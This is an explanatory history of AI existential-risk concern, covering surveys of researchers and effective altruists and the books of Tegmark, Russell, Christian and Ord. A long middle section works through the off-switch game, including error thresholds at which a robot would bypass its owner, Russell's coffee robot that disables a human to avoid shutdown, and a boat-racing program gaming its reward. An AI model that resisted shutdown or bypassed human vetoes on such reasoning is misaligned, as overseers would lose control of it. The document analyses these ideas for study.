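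Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that 68% of respondents to the 2019 survey wanted safety research to have higher priority, a larger share than in 2016. Of 3,030 researchers, 524 answered at least part of the survey. They warned that a change in the definition of safety research might explain the increase. The 2016 definition had listed research on long-term existential risks among its examples, while the 2019 one described making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which hardly anyone would oppose. AI Impacts later restored the 2016 definition and got 69%, so the increase since 2016 was real. If the new wording also made little difference in 2019, most of the increase had happened by then, when newspapers rarely mentioned existential risk.

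Researchers could want more safety research without fearing extinction. Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers to rate how important it was to manage thirteen problems over the next ten years. Researchers gave the highest ratings to bias in criminal justice, the safety of driverless cars, failures of critical systems, privacy and mass surveillance. They rated "value alignment", the item closest to Russell's concern, lower than the American public did.

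### Who replied

At least four in five of the researchers invited did not answer these surveys. The organisers tried to avoid disproportionately attracting people worried about AI. Grace's 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content, and the opening page of AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire mentioned "progress in artificial intelligence" but not risk. In 2016 the team also looked up about 400 people who had not replied. On average, they had more citations than the respondents (4,528 against 2,741) and had been in the field longer (11.1 years against 8.6). Grace and her co-authors call these differences small. The differences mean that the surveys lean towards junior researchers, though neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence.

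Career data cannot show whether people who already cared about the risk were more likely to reply. In the most extreme case, if every researcher who ignored the 2022 survey would have put the worst outcome below 10%, the share putting it at 10% or higher would fall from 48% of respondents to about 8% of those contacted. That is very unlikely, and there is some evidence of how a strongly self-selected group answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, in answer to nearly the same question about extinction or disempowerment. The survey's respondents, a quarter of whom answered 0%, do not resemble that audience.

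Three of the five researchers who ran the 2016 survey had posts at Bostrom's institute, which helped fund it along with the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, and the five thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work. These ties need not have biased the answers, but respondents gave a probability of extinction because people from institutions already working on AI risk decided to ask for one. General newspapers used the result only later. Of the ten notable citations of the 2022 survey that AI Impacts lists, nine date from 2023, including five in the *New York Times*.

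Grace and others repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,321 answered the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, and their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. On the older question with five outcomes, concern may have eased. The share who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance was 38%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), down from 48% the year before, but the pool was nearly four times as large and may have differed in other ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives a range from 37.8% to 51.4% across all the versions of the question. These results do not clearly show that ChatGPT made researchers more worried. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers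 as the benchmark for those of 241 AI models.

### Business and government leaders

Each year the World Economic Forum asks people from business, government, academia and civil society to rate a list of global risks. The item closest to AI risk, "adverse consequences of technological advances", does not separate AI from other technologies. The Forum's *Global Risks* (2016) mentions this item in connection with unemployment and social instability, so jobs seem to have been the main worry.

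Almost 750 people answered the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017). The report lists the five likeliest and the five most damaging risks for each year from 2007 to 2017, and adverse technological advances are on none of the lists. But when the Forum asked respondents which three of twelve emerging technologies most needed better governance, over 40% picked AI and robotics. Only biotechnology was picked about as often. Respondents also expected more good than harm from each of the twelve.

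The 2017 report's chapter on AI goes well beyond the survey. Two of the Forum's staff, Nicholas Davis and Thomas Philbeck, wrote that it might be "prudent – or even morally obligatory" to consider how a machine could improve itself into a superintelligence, though they called such systems "only a theoretical threat" for now. That two people at an elite institution took up the argument is consistent with the migration account. But they cited Bostrom, Russell contributed a box on aligning machines with human values, and one of the report's academic advisers was the Oxford Martin School, to which Bostrom's institute belonged. Later surveys also suggest that their readers did not share this concern. Data fraud and cyber-attacks were the prominent technological concerns among the roughly 1,000 people surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2019* (2019). About two thirds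 expected the risks from fake news and identity theft to grow that year, and three fifths expected the same of lost privacy.

The 2021 edition of the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report* lists adverse technological advances among four "existential threats", alongside weapons of mass destruction, state collapse and biodiversity loss. According to the Forum's *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021), the Forum had asked for the first time when each risk would become a critical threat to the world, and it called those that respondents placed five to ten years ahead "existential". A reposted chart from the report puts adverse technological advances fourth in that group, at 50.2%, behind weapons of mass destruction at 62.7%. This means that half of the respondents expected technology to become a critical threat in five to ten years, which is not evidence that they feared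 extinction or worried more than in 2017.

### Effective altruists

The trend is much clearer among effective altruists. Rethink Priorities surveys them in most years and asks how much priority various causes deserve, on a five-point scale from no resources to "the top priority". In 2015 global poverty was well ahead of every other cause. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, its average rating then fell steadily while that of AI risk rose, and by 2020 AI risk shared second place with research into which causes to prioritise. The *EA Survey 2024* found that only AI risk and animal welfare had risen in priority since 2022.

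The number of people who put AI first is a less consistent measure. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 1,687 respondents named at least one top priority. Global poverty got the most votes, followed by climate change, with AI risk, which had been second in 2018, close behind in third. The ranking depends partly on how finely the list divides long-term causes. When respondents had to choose a single broad area, 41% chose the long-term future, more than chose any other area. Among those who had made AI a top priority, 85% chose it.

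There is no register of effective altruists, so these surveys have no response rate, and the respondents are whoever sees the link and cares enough to take part. Support for work on AI risk also varied a lot within the movement and was higher among people who were more involved. The odds of making AI the top priority were 2.5 times as high for LessWrong members as for non-members, with a margin of error from 1.8 to 3.4. A survey that reached more LessWrong readers one year would show more concern about AI even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing years is also harder because there was no survey in 2016 and the list of causes changed several times.

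People can follow AI closely online without giving high estimates of the risk. A later revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the mean estimate in March 2026 on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and see how well they do. It was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. That is well below the one in ten that Toby Ord gave in 2020. The Metaculus estimate is not directly comparable with the researchers' median, which had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment.

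### Persuasion or recruitment

A group can become more concerned because its members change their minds or because concerned people join it. The 2019 survey of effective altruists offers unusually direct evidence on this. Of the 1,944 people who answered the question, 42% said they now favoured a different cause from the one they favoured when they first got involved, and most of them had started with global poverty. Among those who chose the long-term future as their single area, 55% had changed cause since joining.

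More than half of the movement's longtermists had therefore arrived with some other priority. The movement recruited many of them to help the poor and, over a few years, persuaded them that the long-term future mattered more. That fits the in-house account well, because the change took place among existing members. The figures depend on respondents' memories, though, and leave out anyone who disliked the new direction and left. Rethink Priorities warns that the rising ratings could come from such departures and from new arrivals. Recruitment clearly played some part too, since people who had found the movement through 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, were more likely than others to give AI a high priority.

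Much less is known about the researchers. Their field was growing so fast that AI Impacts contacted more than twice as many people in 2022 as in 2016, so most of the 2022 group cannot have been in the earlier sample. The greater support for safety research may have come largely from newcomers, who entered the field when alignment was already a recognised topic. Zhang and colleagues could match the forecasts of only 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019. As a group, they moved the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving from 2062 to 2076. That shift would make the danger seem further off, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance.

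*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that, even years later, many AI experts had had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Disagreement about the danger was partly associated with how familiar experts were with these ideas. Learning about them may persuade people, or people who are already worried may seek them out, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations.

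## Human Compatible and The Alignment Problem: the argument restated from inside computer science

For people outside the field, books were the easiest way to read about those basic ideas at full length. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) took up Bostrom's argument for general readers, each bringing it closer than the last to the daily work of AI researchers. A fourth book, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, discussed AI alongside other threats to humanity.

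*Life 3.0* takes its title from Tegmark's division of life into three stages. Evolution designs both the bodies and the behaviour of the simplest organisms, humans can rewrite their own behaviour by learning, and a future form of life could redesign its hardware as well. Like Bostrom, Tegmark thought the danger came from very capable machines with the wrong goals and had little to do with malice or consciousness. He described twelve possible futures, including one in which a superintelligence keeps a few people alive like zoo animals and another in which people keep a superintelligence locked up and live off its inventions. He didn't choose a favourite, and invited readers to discuss their preferences on the Future of Life Institute's website. *Publishers Weekly* complained that he called for research on controlling such machines while admitting that control would be almost impossible.

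The hardcover of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* spent two weeks on the *New York Times* general bestseller list and also made its business list in September and October 2017. Barack Obama named it among his favourite books of 2018, and Elon Musk recommended it. Musk had funded the first research grants of the institute Tegmark co-founded, so his recommendation isn't evidence of new interest. The review in *Nature* isn't either, because Russell wrote it and had co-written a 2014 article with Tegmark and Hawking. Obama had no such tie, though a list of favourites doesn't show what he took from the book.

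In the *Wall Street Journal*, Frank Rose wrote that the idea of superintelligence running amok had gained credence in the past few years but that many computer scientists still fiercely opposed it. A physicist and a philosopher were badly placed to answer those opponents, but Russell had worked in AI since the 1980s, and generations of students had learned the subject from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig.

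### The standard model

In *Human Compatible*, published on 8 October 2019, Russell traces the danger to an assumption that underlies nearly all of AI, including his own textbook. Under this assumption, which he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that it achieves that objective.

As in the third step of the argument for AI risk, the objective will leave something out, and the machine has no reason to protect whatever is missing. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, without making an exception for food, and then could not eat. A weak machine with a bad objective does little damage, but a more capable one finds more extreme ways to satisfy it. Under the standard model, progress in AI therefore makes the problem worse.

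Russell's examples include systems already in use. A social media company that tells its software to maximise clicks probably expects it to find posts people like, but the software can also get more clicks by changing people so that they click more readily. In 2015, Google's photo software labelled two Black people as gorillas. Russell blamed this too on a fixed objective, which was to minimise total error. Such an objective can treat every wrong label as equally bad, even though some are far more hurtful than others.

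He proposes three principles as a replacement:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell meant these principles as guidance for engineers, not as rules to be written into a machine. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far into the future, and "behaviour" covers any choice between options. Giving an order is such a choice, so it is evidence of what a person wants. A machine built this way would treat "make paperclips" as strong evidence that its owner wants some paperclips, but as very weak evidence that she wants the planet converted into them.

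The mathematical version is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell developed with Russell. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hadfield-Menell described it as a two-player game in which a human and an AI system share a goal. Only the human knows the goal, and the system has to learn it from their interactions.

Learning what a person wants is hard even in simple cases. In an example from the book, someone values a paperclip at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, but a machine has excellent evidence that she values it at 80 cents. If the machine gives the weekday difference no probability at the start, no amount of evidence will lead it to learn the difference. But if it allows for every possibility, it may learn only what she wanted at one minute of one day. Russell wants the machine to give every logically possible preference some probability, however small, and says that no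 working system yet solves this problem.

### The off-switch calculation

The book's reason for optimism is a result that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved in *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell was one of the paper's four authors, and Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute helped fund it. The paper concerns the fourth step of the argument for AI risk, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown.

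A robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a human veto it. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good the plan is for her.

Russell gives a numerical example, which Neth (2025) reproduces in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. A robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. As far as it knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Doing nothing is worth 0.

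- If the robot books at once, the average result is the midpoint of the range, (−40 + 60) ÷ 2 = 10.
- If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that the booking is good for her. She then approves it, and its average value is 30. There is a 40% chance that it is bad for her, and then she refuses and gets 0. The average is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Asking is better by 8 because her veto blocks the booking in the 40% of cases where it would have left her worse off, by 20 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, although nobody programmed it to be obedient. If she stops it, it learns that the plan was bad for her, and a robot whose goal is to do what is best for her has no reason to continue.

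The general theorem is that if the human approves a plan exactly when it is good for her, asking her is never worse than acting or switching off without asking. If U is the plan's value to her and E is the average over the robot's beliefs, then E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0). The left side is the value of asking, since she rejects any plan with negative value and the result is zero instead. The right side is the best the robot can do by itself, either acting or switching off. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot believes the plan could be good but could also be bad.

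The robot gains less by asking when it is more confident, and nothing when it is certain the plan is good. Neth also considers a more confident robot, which thinks the booking is worth between −10 and +90. Booking at once is now worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The advantage of asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5, so even a small drawback, such as a delay, could outweigh it.

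The theorem also assumes that the human never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to humans who choose wrongly with any given probability. In the hotel example, how much error the robot should tolerate before it stops asking depends heavily on its confidence. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, whatever is at stake. She then sometimes refuses good bookings and approves bad ones, so asking is worth 18 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e*. That is less than 10, the value of booking at once, when *e* is more than about 31%. For the confident robot, the limit is about 1.2%.

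| | Unsure robot (−40 to +60) | Confident robot (−10 to +90) |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | 40 |
| Ask an owner who never errs | 18 | 40.5 |
| Advantage of asking | 8 | 0.5 |
| Owner's error rate at which the advantage is gone | about 31% | about 1.2% |

The confident robot would therefore bypass an owner who makes more than about one mistake in 80 decisions, and most people make more mistakes than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a milder kind of error, most likely when little is at stake, but they also found that a robot defers only if its uncertainty is large enough compared with the human's unreliability. Their example of a robot that shouldn't defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

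This is a serious difficulty for the larger plan. As the robot learns what people want, which it is supposed to do, it gains less and less from asking. Russell's demand that it never rule out any preference keeps that gain above zero, but perhaps only just. Designers can't simply add more uncertainty either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much of it makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also pointed out that in their game the robot can get information only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information it needed, and only then decide whether to stop.

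### LeCun, Zador and Mitchell

Some of Russell's peers thought nobody would be foolish enough to create the problem he was trying to solve. In 2019 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short article in *Scientific American*. Like Pinker, they argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate. Russell answered on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

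Russell described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best solution includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no emotions or survival instinct. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation.

LeCun accepted the logic but thought it applied only in "a fantasy world" where engineers were clever enough to build a superintelligence but stupid enough to give it a crude objective without safeguards. Cars would be deadly without brakes, he said, so people fit brakes. He also argued that engineers could correct the objective when something went wrong, that a second, specialised machine could neutralise a rogue one, and that a robot sent to fetch coffee would lose its drive for self-preservation once it had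 delivered the coffee.

Zador questioned whether attacking people was the best way for a robot to avoid being switched off. A robot that isn't all-powerful would take a big risk by attacking, since people would retaliate, and an all-powerful one could protect itself in other ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid. This is a good answer, because people would have lost control of Zador's robot even though it harmed no one.

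The most concrete part of the exchange was about LeCun's own employer, Facebook, which he said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since clever engineers had evidently put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary correction of the kind he had been describing. Both readings are fair, because the case shows that competent people do install bad objectives and that they can replace them while they are still in charge.

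By the end they agreed on more than the tone suggested. LeCun granted that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective, so people must be able to change it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. He also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, which was fair in 2019, and compared the debate to arguing about the sex of angels. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio himself worried that mistakes had been local only because the agents making them were weak, and that more powerful systems would leave less time to react. His worry is a version of the fifth step, the permanence of a loss of control, and Facebook's change of objective provides little evidence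 about that step.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disputed an earlier step in the argument. Her *New York Times* opinion piece *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), which other papers reprinted, responded to Russell's book and to another *Times* article. In one of Russell's examples, a machine removes the acid from the oceans and suffocates humanity in the process. Mitchell denied that such a machine could be generally intelligent. She argued that general intelligence requires common sense, values and social judgment, which would restrain the machine. She also doubted that a machine could match the flexibility of human thought and keep the speed and precision of a computer.

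Mitchell's objection contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which LeCun never disputed. If "intelligence" includes good values by definition, a ruthless machine doesn't count as intelligent, but it can still be dangerous. Mitchell therefore needs to claim that a machine without good values could not be very capable, which is a claim about engineering. She may be right that a capable machine must understand what people mean. But understanding is not enough under the standard model, because a machine can predict that people will be horrified and still have an objective that gives their horror no weight. Russell's second and third principles are meant to connect the machine's understanding of people to its objective.

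Russell and Mitchell met again on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021. The motion called the quest for true AI "one of the great existential risks of our time", according to *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. According to a listener's account, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, they spent much of the time on the meaning of "intelligence". Mitchell still held that a truly intelligent machine would understand an incomplete instruction. Russell again used the story of King Midas. The Computing Community Consortium, an American computing body on whose council Mitchell sat, quotes him as saying that AI needed a new foundation and that nobody knew how long there was to build one.

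### One story from biased software to extinction

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* appeared in October 2020. Christian had already published popular books on computer science, and he based this one on many interviews with researchers. Russell had used current failures to introduce the dangers of future machines, whereas Christian spent most of his book on the failures and the research on them, and discussed long-term dangers near the end.

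The first of the book's three parts, "Prophecy", is about systems that learn to make predictions from data. It follows neural networks from the perceptron of the 1950s to AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the modern boom in 2012. Its central case is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. The journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as high risk far more often than white people. The company behind it replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. Both statements can be true, because an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both ways if the recorded rates of reoffending differ between the groups. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness to choose. People also often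 can't see how such a system arrives at its answer.

The second part, "Agency", moves from systems that predict to systems that act. Christian starts with behaviourist psychology and the discovery of what dopamine does in the brain, then explains reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The great success is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself. But designers have to choose the reward, and a program may find an unintended way to collect it. In one well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points, and never finished the race. Christian also describes work on curiosity, in which a program rewards itself for finding something new.

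The third part, "Normativity", is about how a machine could learn what people want without a written objective. It could imitate them, but a debate in moral philosophy shows why that is risky. Possibilists think you should take the first step of the best plan even if you know you won't manage the rest, and actualists think you shouldn't. A machine that imitates people can run into the problem with possibilism if it copies an expert driver's boldest move but lacks the skill to follow it through. Another method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell pioneered in 1998. It infers what people are trying to achieve from what they do. This part also introduces effective altruism, existential risk and the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

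Joining these subjects gave the argument real cases, which Bostrom's book had lacked. The third step, that goals are hard to specify, no longer rested on thought experiments about paperclips. A reader who cared about racial bias in the courts but had no patience for superintelligence could start from COMPAS and find that researchers worried about bias and superintelligence were working on related problems.

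These cases are evidence that a future machine will have a flawed objective, but they add little to the case that people would then be unable to fix it. A reader could accept everything Christian reports about biased software and still agree with LeCun. COMPAS did not resist correction or try to gain resources, and the courts could have stopped using it at any time. The boat program exploited its reward in a game that its designers could switch off.

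The word "alignment" also covers two difficulties here. One is getting a program to do what its designers want, and the control problem is mostly about this. Everyone knew what the boat's designers wanted, but the program did something else. The other difficulty is deciding what to want. People disagreed about that in the case of COMPAS, and a machine perfectly aligned with the court's wishes might still have been unfair to defendants.

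### Reviews, prizes and the Reith Lectures

*Human Compatible* got mostly good reviews in newspapers. Ian Sample in the *Guardian* called it "the most important book on AI this year", and Richard Waters of the *Financial Times* praised its "bracing intellectual rigour". James McConnachie in the *Times* found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy. The book made the longlist for the *Financial Times* and McKinsey business book award.

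Two longer reviews differed on Russell's use of present-day harms. Kanta Dihal, who studied stories about AI at Cambridge, praised his writing in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal 2020), a review for *Physics Today*, and called the book one of the clearest introductions to AI. Her main complaint was that too many people were writing about superintelligence when software was already causing injustice. She thought global warming or a world war was much more likely than superintelligence to ruin the next generation's lives. She agreed with a view Russell quotes, that "a couple of bright people" should start on the problem, provided it really was only a few.

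The quotation comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020). Alexander thought that Russell had made too much of the present harms. He wrote that faked videos had so far done little damage, and that the evidence that social media turned people into extremists was weak. He thought people who had raised the alarm over these might lose their credibility before a real emergency. But he could see why Russell had done it. Readers already believed that AI was causing trouble, so Russell only had to add that future AI would cause more. Bostrom's book had been openly strange, whereas Alexander could imagine his mother reading Russell's and agreeing with it. He valued the book partly because its existence showed that a top scientist now considered the subject worth writing about.

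Dihal tells a story that shows why this respectability mattered. At a World Economic Forum meeting, someone asked Russell when superintelligence might arrive. He guessed it would be within his children's lifetime and stressed that he was speaking off the record. Within two hours, the *Daily Telegraph* published his remark with pictures of Terminator robots.

*The Alignment Problem* had an easier reception than *Human Compatible*. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who reviewed *Human Compatible* for *Nature*, was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. The AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, who reviewed Christian's book for the same journal, was positive and compared it favourably with Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, a book about the industry's social and environmental harms. The difference may only reflect the reviewers' tastes, but it is consistent with Christian's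 approach having made the subject acceptable to people who worked on present harms. The journalist Ezra Klein invited Christian onto his *New York Times* podcast in June 2021 and called the book the best he had read on AI's key technical and moral questions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, listed it among the books that had inspired him that year.

At the end of 2021 Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks by a prominent thinker, under the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. Of the four lectures, one was about weapons and one about jobs, subjects that had been in the news throughout the period. The other two were about the arrival of general-purpose AI and how people might keep control of it. The lectures probably gave the full argument its largest general audience in Britain between the warnings of 2014–2015 and the release of ChatGPT,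 and Russell gave them at the invitation of a broadcaster with no stake in the field.

| | *Life 3.0* | *Human Compatible* | *The Alignment Problem* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | AI researcher, publicly concerned since at least 2014 | Science writer |
| List or prize | *New York Times* bestseller list, two weeks | *Financial Times* and McKinsey award longlist, 2019 | Schmidt award for science communication, 2022 |
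| Prominent admirers | Barack Obama, Elon Musk | Daniel Kahneman, Judea Pearl, Yoshua Bengio | Ezra Klein, Satya Nadella |

### Reading the reviews as evidence

Publishers rarely release sales figures, and no reliable public total exists for any of the three books. Bestseller lists are a poor substitute because they only rank a book against others sold that week. Even exact sales figures would not show how many buyers finished a book or believed it.

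Reviews and prizes are better evidence about editors and judges than about readers. They show that people who controlled space in newspapers and on the radio considered the subject respectable, which counts against the retreat account among educated readers, but they can't show that these readers changed their minds. Advance praise is weaker evidence still, since publishers seek it from people likely to be kind. CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019) quotes eleven named people. Three of them, Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees, had helped to found institutes concerned with existential risk, and a fourth was Christian, whose own book came out a year later. The notice also quotes *Nature* as calling the book "a major stride in AI studies", but doesn't mention Leslie's doubts.

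One of the eleven, Judea Pearl, did report a change of mind. Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning under uncertainty, wrote that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". He was highly regarded in the field and had not been a prominent voice on AI risk, so he is the kind of example that would support the migration account. However, he is only one person, and he was writing for a book jacket.

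The timing suggests that *Human Compatible* did not have a large effect on AI researchers in general. It came out in October 2019, and most of the rise in their support for safety research had probably happened by that autumn. Russell may have influenced colleagues earlier through talks and papers, or he may have been part of a change that was happening anyway.

The books had clearly limited reach among people who weren't looking for the subject. Nerlich's remark about car tyres dates from 2023, more than two years after Christian published a book with "alignment" in its title. The *New York Times* placed his book first in a list of the five best on AI, but not until January 2024, after ChatGPT had given far more people a reason to read about AI.

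The authors fit the in-house account of who carried the argument better than the migration account. Tegmark and Russell had both been warning about AI by 2014. Christian is the closest to a newcomer, and he learned the subject from researchers already working on it. But among the readers, Obama, Nadella, Klein and the BBC's editors had no obvious ties to the institutions, so an elite audience outside the field was evidently willing to listen by 2021. The reviews don't show what, if anything, these readers did with the argument.

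### What became of the machine that asks first

Russell's proposal has been less successful than his diagnosis. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he still presented it as a proposal and wrote that the standard model would become "progressively untenable" as the difficulty of specifying objectives began to affect real applications.

The companies that built the large language models took only part of his advice. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to score well by that prediction. This follows the third principle, since the information comes from human behaviour. But the predicted score then serves as the objective, much as in the standard model, and the procedure does not guarantee the kind of uncertainty that makes asking worthwhile in the hotel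 example. Language models usually understand incomplete instructions, as Mitchell expected of intelligent machines, but they may not always act on what they understand.

Researchers sympathetic to Russell had doubts about the design from the start. In *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a 2019 response, someone who had worked at his centre objected that the design needs many components to be "right enough". For instance, the machine must model human mistakes well and work out what people believe while still learning what they want. The writer thought it might be safer to build a machine that estimates how a person would rate each possible action and picks the one with the highest rating.

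Neth's paper in *Philosophical Studies* makes a more fundamental criticism. The off-switch theorem resembles a result by I. J. Good, the statistician who had warned about "ultraintelligent" machines. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, assuming an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that advanced AI may not meet either condition. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse information because it might be misleading. Perfect updating is also too demanding for any realistic computer, so a sensible machine would assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Even if that probability is small, there will be some situation in which the machine does better by not asking a human.

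A machine that values information may still misunderstand the answer. If there is a small chance that it mistakes "yes" for "no", the calculation is the same as for an owner who makes mistakes, and when the robot is already confident, even a very low error rate can make asking worse than acting without asking. The exact threshold depends on the numbers, but asking is no longer guaranteed to be worthwhile.

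Neth does not show that such machines would usually resist being switched off. The hotel robot with wide uncertainty still does better by asking its owner, even if the owner is wrong a quarter of the time. He also grants that nothing in current designs, such as the transformer networks behind language models, obviously corresponds to an agent that maximises expected utility, so neither the theorem nor his objections apply directly to the systems people now use. Work on the idea continues mostly where it began, and Neth thanks the audience at the seventh annual workshop of Russell's centre for comments.

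## The Precipice: AI as the largest of humanity's risks

Tegmark, Russell and Christian each wrote a book about AI. *The Precipice*, by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, instead compares AI with asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and ranks it as the largest risk. The book came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March, as Covid-19 was shutting both countries down. Within eighteen months a British prime minister had quoted Ord at the United Nations, so the book is a good test of what officials took from this literature.

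Ord had already helped to start the effective altruism movement and advised the World Economic Forum and the British Prime Minister's Office, according to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours.

### What would count, and why it would matter

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a permanent dystopia, and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans but would not count, because Europe recovered. Ord dates the catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which may come long before anyone dies. If warming passed a point of no return this century and destroyed civilisation in the 2300s, the existential catastrophe would have occurred this century.

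The broad definition matters for AI because Ord does not predict that a machine with the wrong goals would kill everyone. He told Wiblin and colleagues that people might be the most interesting thing such a machine had access to. It could keep them alive but leave them no say over their future.

Theron Pummer, who reviewed *The Precipice* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds five moral arguments in it. A catastrophe would harm people alive now. It would prevent trillions of good future lives. It would waste what past generations sacrificed to build. A prudent humanity, like a prudent person, would not gamble with its whole future. And humans may be the only rational beings in the universe. The moral case does not depend on accepting all five arguments, or longtermism. "There is already a strong moral case just from the immediate effects", Ord writes.

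This was partly because Ord wanted to make a case that anyone could accept. He thought effective altruists had discussed the subject in too "mathsy" a way, multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of lives.

### Adding up the table

The book's best-known page is a table of Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years. The last column below shows what the total risk would be if one risk disappeared and the others stayed the same.

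| Risk | Ord's estimate | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 8.7% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 15.0% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 15.0% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 16.2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 17.8% |
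| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 17.8% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 17.8% |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 17.8% |

Multiplying the chances of escaping each risk gives the chance of escaping them all. For the six largest human-made sources and "other environmental damage", this is 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 18%, which is between 1 in 5 and 1 in 6. Ord gives 1 in 6. The calculation treats the risks as independent, and the total is somewhat lower if they tend to occur together.

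Removing AI cuts the total risk by half, to about 1 in 11. Removing both nuclear war and climate change would only lower it from 17.8% to 17.7%. The four risks people usually quote from the table (AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change) come to 13%. Most of the remainder is in two loose categories, one for dangers nobody has thought of yet and one for a mixture that includes nanotechnology, dystopian regimes and microbes brought back from other planets.

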